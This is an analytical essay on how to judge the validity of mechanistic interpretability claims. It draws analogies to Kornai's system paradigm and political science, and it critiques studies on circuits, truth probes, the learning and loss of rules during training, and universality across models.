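Mechanistic Validity, an online framework from 2026, combines construct validity with standards from experimental design, neuroscience and pharmacology. *The Five Validity Types* sets out its parts, and *Case Study* applies the framework to the indirect-object circuit.

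| Type of validity | Question | Verdict on the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Is the thing claimed a coherent concept? | Partial |
| Measurement | Are the instruments trustworthy? | Partial |
| Internal | Does the evidence show that these components carry out the computation? | Causally suggestive |
| External | Does the claim hold beyond the conditions tested? | Weak |
| Interpretive | Does the evidence support the story about the mechanism? | Strong |

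The order matters because a researcher cannot measure something undefined or draw causal conclusions from an unreliable instrument. The framework ranks claims in five tiers: proposed, causally suggestive, triangulated, mechanistically supported and validated. According to the framework, no published interpretability paper has reached the top tier.

*Case Study* gives the circuit an overall verdict of "Causally suggestive, approaching Mechanistically supported". This seems generous, because it skips the tier in between, and the higher tier requires external validity, which *Case Study* rates as weak. *Case Study* also treats 87% as the damage from removing the circuit, but 87% is the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovered by itself.

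The framework is also inconsistent about the name "name mover". *The Five Validity Types* uses "this head implements name-moving" as an example of a claim that goes beyond what ablation can support. *Case Study* considers the label well supported because the heads' weights have a structure suited to copying names. The weights do add something to the ablation results, but discriminant evidence is missing, since *Case Study* records no test of whether the circuit's heads also matter for other tasks. If the name movers copy cities and dates as readily as names, "copier" would be a better label.

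### Must a network's features match human concepts?

A network learns whatever helps it predict text, and its categories need not match the ones people use. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that most truth probes assume a single line from false to true. Statements that are neither have no place on that line, but the probes still classify them as true or false with high confidence. The paper adds that a probe may reflect the researchers' labelling choices more than the model's own representations. Someone could conclude that judging a feature by any human concept is unfair.

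This is a good objection to many labels, but not to the standard. A researcher who calls a feature "deception" has to defend the claim that it measures deception, even if the network has no such concept. The researcher can instead describe what the feature responds to, at whatever length that takes, or just number it. A description in unfamiliar terms still has to agree with other evidence, rule out the closest alternatives and predict new cases.

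Political scientists also revise concepts after seeing how cases score on them. Some governments in Central and South America won elections but had little control over their armed forces, and they still counted as democratic under existing definitions. Scholars therefore added the condition that elected governments must have real power to rule. Adcock and Collier approve of such "friendly amendments".

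The same thing has begun to happen with truth probes. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) proposes that they capture what a model believes, which can differ from what is true, and shows that their scores predict when a model will retract an answer. This supports the new name because the researchers did not train the probes on retractions. Without that test, they would only have changed the name after the fact to fit scores that did not match the old one.

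A more accurate label can show that an instrument is less useful than it seemed. For example, people cannot rely on a probe for what a model believes to detect when the model is wrong, because the probe would not flag a myth that the model believes.

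## Kornai's system paradigm and explanations of whole networks

Researchers could label every feature in a network correctly and still not understand how the network works. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats it as the field's central oddity that people know every individual part of a network but don't understand the system. Some social scientists start from the system instead, an approach the Hungarian economist János Kornai called the system paradigm.

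### Societies as systems

In *The System Paradigm*, Kornai (1998) traces the approach to Karl Marx and to two fierce opponents of socialism, Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek. Marx's conclusions were the opposite of theirs, but all three asked some of the same questions, such as how politics, the economy and ideology affect one another. Kornai leaves out Oskar Lange, who wrote a famous model of a socialist economy, because Lange ignored what sort of government would run such an economy and why the head of a state firm would follow the model's rules.

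Researchers who use the paradigm study a society as a whole, across the boundaries between economics, politics and history. They focus more on lasting institutions, such as property rights and the distribution of power, than on events, and they explain those institutions partly by how they arose. They expect people's preferences to change when the system changes. They assume that every system has built-in defects, which a government can reduce but not remove. They explain a trait of one system mainly by comparing it with the corresponding trait of another.

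The American political scientist David Easton used the word "system" differently from Kornai. In the model he developed in the 1950s and 1960s, people's demands and support are the inputs to a political system. The authorities turn these into decisions and policies, and the results affect what people demand next. Easton wanted a model that would fit any government, so a democracy and a dictatorship have the same diagram. The model helps researchers ask how governments survive under pressure, but it leaves largely unexamined the institutions between input and output, which Kornai compares. Studying a language model only through its prompts and answers is closer to Easton's approach than to Kornai's.

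### Shortage under socialism

*The System Paradigm Revisited* (Kornai, 2016) defines the socialist system by three primary traits: a communist party rules, the state owns most property, and officials rather than markets coordinate most economic activity. The party enforces the other two traits. "Socialist" here means countries that communist parties actually ruled, not an ideal. Six secondary traits tend to follow from the primary ones.

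| Trait | Capitalist system | Socialist system |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | Surplus | Shortage |
| Labour | More workers than jobs | More jobs than workers |
| Technical progress | Fast | Slow |
| Income inequality | High | Low |
| Organisations that lose money | Must usually bear the loss | Can often expect a rescue |
| Corruption | Sellers mostly bribe buyers | Buyers mostly bribe sellers |

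Suppose a butcher's shop in Warsaw has no meat in 1980. A bad harvest, an incompetent minister or the system could be to blame. If the minister were to blame, the shortage should end when the minister leaves, and countries with better ministers should not have it. In Kornai's account, all socialist systems were prone to shortage, even under leaders as different as Joseph Stalin, János Kádár in Hungary and Nicolae Ceaușescu in Romania, so he attributes the tendency to the system.

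A trait must also be uncommon in the other system. Kornai leaves repression off his list because capitalist dictatorships have been ruthless too, and he leaves out incompetent leaders for the same reason. He allows for exceptions, such as unsold goods in Soviet warehouses and queues for a new film in rich capitalist countries.

Circumstances still affect how strong a trait is. In the 1980s, shortages were severe in the Soviet Union, Poland and Romania but milder in East Germany. Kornai compares this to an inherited risk of heart disease, which leads to illness more often in people who smoke and don't exercise. The system is also only one of several causes. The pace of innovation, for example, depends on schools and research funding as well.

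### How much comparison protects against post hoc fitting

If someone blames Poland's shortages on the socialist system, their explanation can be tested against Hungary, Romania and every other socialist country, whereas someone who blames Polish politics can always find a suitable event in Polish history. The systemic explanation also implies that shortages should end when the system does. After 1989, researchers could observe the same countries under a different system, which Kornai likens to a laboratory experiment.

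Kornai also finds the trait in health care in much of Europe, where care is more or less free and officials allocate much of it. He calls it an island of socialism in a capitalist sea, with the familiar queues, waiting lists and rationing. This is better evidence than one more socialist country would be, provided that he didn't use hospitals to build the theory. But low prices could explain the queues more simply, because people demand more of anything whose price is far too low. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need cases where officials allocate a service but charge a realistic price for it.

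Kornai "distilled" his list of traits from the countries he was describing, so the fact that they fit the list cannot confirm it. He sets no threshold for "dominant" state ownership and asks whether 70% would count when 69% would not. He also calls the primary traits necessary and sufficient for the secondary ones, but then says the primary traits produce the secondary ones only with a certain probability. If a socialist country had no shortages, a defender could reply that shortage is only a tendency, or that the country was not really socialist. The claim would be firmer if Kornai had specified in advance how many exceptions would refute it.

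Kornai acknowledges that the paradigm "only half-meets" the criteria of strict scientific method, because researchers who use it argue carefully and compare cases but don't insist on mathematical proof or statistical tests. He thinks they have to accept this looser standard to study questions that narrower models leave out.

He also admits that the paradigm has a poor record of prediction. Marx expected socialism to replace capitalism. Hayek thought that a country that started down the road of state planning could not stop, but several did. Kornai correctly doubted that reforms would save socialism, but he didn't foresee how quickly it would collapse. In his defence, he says that economists can predict how a price rise affects demand for meat because people buy meat all the time, whereas the Soviet Union collapsed only once. That excuses failing to predict the date of the collapse, but not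 failing to predict what a given reform will do, since more than two dozen countries were going through similar reforms by the 1990s.

### Leeson's challenge

Explaining people's behavior by the system they belong to can make them seem controlled by it, and rational-choice theorists object to explanations that leave out people's reasons. In 1971, Kornai rejected a version of their theory that assumes people choose whatever they prefer among the options they see. He called it a tautology because whatever someone chooses counts as what they preferred.

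Kaiser and Leeson (2023), in *Why rational choice?*, accept that no observation could refute this assumption but argue that Kornai misunderstood its purpose. They treat it as a kind of grammar, a rule that explanations should take the form "if people have these goals and face these constraints, we would expect this behaviour". An explanation can still be wrong about the goals or constraints.

Kaiser and Leeson's example is the Azande of Central Africa, who settled disputes by consulting oracles in rituals that involved sacrificing chickens. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard thought the Azande kept up the practice because they held a false theory of causation. Leeson argues instead that the ritual gave roughly random verdicts, and that letting chance settle a quarrel left both sides better off than a confrontation would. Kaiser and Leeson reject Evans-Pritchard's kind of explanation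 because it gives no reason why people would keep choosing the practice.

They present their argument as a reconciliation with Kornai, and the two approaches are compatible. A manager whose losses the state will cover has little reason to economise and good reason to hoard materials that may be unavailable next month. Explaining the manager's behaviour adds a step between the system and the shortage, and a researcher can check that step, for instance in a factory's inventory records.

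But their standard offers little protection against post hoc fitting. They judge the reasoning in an explanation by whether its audience finds the reasons sufficient, and a clever researcher can find a sensible reason for almost any custom. Their better suggestion is to look for several seemingly unrelated choices that the same reasons would explain. The grammar doesn't apply to the parts of a network, because an attention head has no goals. Accepting an explanation because it makes sense is still dangerous there, as the readable features in random transformers show.

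### Can the parts explain the whole?

No published work seems to apply Kornai's paradigm to neural networks, so the comparison here is this report's own. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a related argument about wholes and parts in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, without mentioning Kornai. They argue that large networks are complex systems, in which behaviour arises from countless weak interactions. In their view, researchers shouldn't expect to understand a model neuron by neuron, just as meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule.

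Their essay, published by AI Frontiers, also argues from size. The parameters of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can absorb perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model would not need to be so large. Any short explanation must therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. One method for highlighting the important parts of an image gave nearly the same pictures after researchers randomised some of the network's layers. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering.

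The size argument is strong against the hope of a short and complete account of a large model, but weaker against an explanation of a single behaviour, which doesn't have to compress the rest of the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott also have a stake in the outcome, since they recommend a method they say they have used in their own work. That method also carries the risk of fitting a story afterwards, so a pattern across thousands of neurons that someone names "honesty" needs the same checks as a single feature with that name.

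The blog post *against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies to similar criticism. It concedes that a complete understanding at the level of neurons is neither likely nor desirable, but argues that it may not be necessary. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand without knowing how its crystals are arranged, because small-scale details affect the bridge only through a few quantities, such as heat and strain. If networks have a similar separation of scales, researchers could check for deception at the level where it occurs and ignore most of the detail below that level. Dmitry, the post's author, doesn't consider this more than 50% likely and offers it only to show that the pessimistic conclusion does not follow from complexity.

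*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the levels of explanation depend on each other. It compares the mathematics of training to physics, research on mechanisms to biology, and research on a model's abilities and personality to psychology. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) similarly warns against separating the study of behaviour from the study of mechanisms. It agrees with the critics that neurons and attention heads often have no clear function of their own, but concludes that researchers need better ways to divide up a network.

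Kornai accepts narrow analysis as a tool, as long as researchers ask what they must not leave out. He says many Western economists who advised Eastern European governments after 1990 failed to ask this and analysed parts of the economy as if the rest stood still. In the indirect-object circuit, the later MLPs are an obvious omission. Leaving them out doesn't make the findings about the name movers wrong, but it means those findings don't explain how the model does the task.

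### Explaining a network by its training

Kornai expects researchers to explain institutions partly by their history. Naomi Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) argues that researchers should explain networks the same way. Saphra uses "creationism" for the habit of examining only the finished model, as if it had never developed. In Saphra's example, Europeans once thought that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was being a good Christian host. They could see that the bird had been tricked only by considering how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved.

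A feature that looks important in a finished network may be a leftover, like the human tailbone. Early in training, language models behave much like tables of common word sequences, and they learn more of the structure of language later. A feature that was useful early on could remain after it stops doing anything. Other features may be side effects of training and may never have had a function.

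Saphra gives an example from her own research. She and her colleagues trained text classifiers from different random seeds, and the resulting models fell into distinct clusters that handled new data differently. They suspected that training runs became trapped in one cluster or another, but one cluster might have contained slower runs that would eventually reach the other. They couldn't tell which from the finished models, so they looked at checkpoints, which are copies saved earlier in training. Models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it over time, which supported their explanation, although some models did move to the better cluster.

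When developers have saved checkpoints, researchers can easily use them as another test of an explanation. Saphra acknowledges that this cannot replace experiments. If a head appears at the same moment as an ability, the head may produce the ability, or both may result from something else in training. To find out which, researchers have to intervene in training.

### A rule that a model learned and lost

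Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, did intervene. They trained some copies of a small language model, with 11.5 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and others on web text, where "he" is more common overall than "she". They then tested whether the model used "she" after a girl's name. Given "Sue cried because", it passes if it assigns a higher probability to "she" than to "he".

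In one run on web text, the model passed 94% of the tests by step 925 of 4,400 but almost none by step 3,500. The training text had not changed, and the failure did not show in the model's overall prediction error. The model still passed the tests with boys' names, where "he" is correct. Models still followed the rule at the end of all nine runs on TinyStories but none of the nine on web text, although one of the web-text runs finished at 77%, just under the 80% pass mark.

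To see what had happened, Li and Sreedhar tracked a margin inside each run:

margin = average of [log P("she") − log P("he")] over prompts with girls' names.

The margin is positive when the rule is stronger than the model's tendency to write "he". In the two web runs where this measure passed its quality check, the margin fell below zero within 100 steps of the collapse. The model still retained how such sentences work, but its growing tendency to write "he" had overtaken the rule. In an exploratory analysis, one attention head in the last layer accounted for 75–90% of the margin in runs where the rule survived, while the collapsed runs had no such dominant head.

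Someone who examined only the finished web model would find no working rule and might conclude that the model had never learned one. In another experiment, Li and Sreedhar changed every "an" before a vowel to "a" in TinyStories, and the model trained on that text never learned when to use "an". Both models finished with scores near zero, so only the checkpoints show that the web model had once learned the rule.

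The "an" experiment was part of a series in which they changed different shares of the text. Accuracy fell from 96% with no changes to 67% with half of the cases changed, 29% with three quarters changed and zero with all of them changed. Scores for unrelated rules stayed within five percentage points of normal. Changing all the relevant pronouns after girls' names destroyed the "she" rule in all three runs, while changing 44% of them destroyed it in none.

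Li and Sreedhar then tried to save the rule in the web model by adding passages that paired girls' names with "she" and boys' names with "he", at up to three times the density of such evidence in TinyStories. No run recovered the rule while still passing the tests with boys' names. In case too much of the evidence had come after the collapse, they put all of it before that point, but this also failed. One run reached 100% while the extra passages lasted, then lost the rule after the passages stopped.

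They conclude that the same edit that destroys a rule cannot restore it. The results support a weaker conclusion, because the two edits differ in more than direction. The destructive edit was made to TinyStories and changed the evidence about names that appear in the test. For the rescue, they used web text with names that were not in the test, so that a model could not pass by memorising the new passages. That was sensible, but it meant that the model had to generalise from one set of names to another to recover, which it did not have to do to fail. A fairer comparison would start training on the altered TinyStories and switch to the original partway through.

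The results of the study's registered predictions show which of its claims are strongest. Of 42 predictions, 22 passed and 12 failed. Li and Sreedhar left the other eight unscored because a measure or an edit had failed its quality check. All three scored predictions about destroying the "she" rule passed. Li and Sreedhar also predicted that the "an" rule would survive when they changed half the cases, but it fell below the pass mark in all three runs.

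Their theory of how much evidence a rule needs did worse. They had expected rules with more supporting evidence, relative to competing evidence, to do better within each set of web runs. This held in one set and was reversed in the other two, partly because their counting program missed every girl's name in the web text. The abstract nevertheless describes a rule's survival as predictable from one statistic, the frequency of supporting evidence. That claim is too strong for the comparison between TinyStories and web text, which differ in many other ways. The "an" series is better evidence that frequency matters, since it changed the frequency within a single collection, but nobody can yet predict where the tipping point will be.

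### Which findings recur in other networks

Kornai's distinction between system and circumstance has a rough counterpart in networks. The random seed is a circumstance, while the architecture, training data and training method make up the system. If a finding about one network disappears when researchers change only the seed, it doesn't hold for that kind of network in general.

Researchers first have to decide what would count as the same finding. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so nobody should expect head 3 to do the same job in two networks. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which components of two networks might correspond:

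- They do the same job.
- They appear at the same stage of training.
- They are in similar positions, such as the middle layers.
- They interact with other components in the same way.
- Their weights or activations have a similar geometry.

Trott compared when and where one simple kind of head, which attends to the previous token, appears in different networks. He used 36 networks from the Pythia family, in four sizes with nine seeds each. Strong previous-token heads appeared at around step 1,000, after the network had read roughly two billion tokens. The training step alone accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention to the previous token. The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest model, for instance, the strongest heads were sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4.

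A claim about when these heads form therefore generalises better than a claim about where they are. But Trott identified the heads only by their attention patterns and did not test what they contribute to the output. All 36 networks also had closely related architectures and the same training data, so the timing they share might not hold for other architectures or data.

Li and Sreedhar tested the "she" rule more widely, using public checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and of OLMo-1B, which another organisation trained on different data. The rule appeared early in every model. It then collapsed in the smaller Pythia models, most severely in the smallest, but not in those with 410 million parameters or more. These models all seem to learn the rule, but whether they keep it depends on their size. Li and Sreedhar had predicted the order of the collapses but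 not their exact depth. Similarly, the sign-error study found that errors arose late in most of the models, but that the same edit corrected them much more easily in some than in others.

Broader patterns seem to recur more widely. Simon and colleagues review evidence that networks with different seeds, widths and architectures represent inputs in similar ways, and that the similarity grows as models improve. They add that the result depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* proposes that two training runs learn the same features up to a rotation, so the features' directions match once researchers rotate one network's activations to align with the other's. This would explain why the same concept can have different coordinates in two networks. Researchers need to find the rotation using some of the features and test it on the rest, because some rotation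 will align any two equally large sets of perpendicular directions, whatever they represent.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the evidence supports a weak form of universality, in which some attention patterns, features and circuits recur across models. If universality is only this weak, even a complete explanation of one model might not apply to another. Researchers can address this by repeating each study on several models, which is becoming easier. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes a search for the indirect-object circuit in six model families. The search used no family-specific tuning, and its slowest run took about six minutes.

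Finding the same circuit in ten models may still provide less evidence than it appears to. Kornai counts 47 post-socialist countries, but many were once parts of the Soviet Union and others had copied its institutions, so they provide far fewer than 47 independent tests. Language models from different companies likewise learn from much of the same web text, and most are transformers. A circuit that recurs in all of them could be due to the text, the architecture or the task itself. Kornai could not give Poland's institutions to a country with a different history, but researchers can train small networks of two architectures on each of two collections of text and see whether the circuit depends on the architecture or the text.
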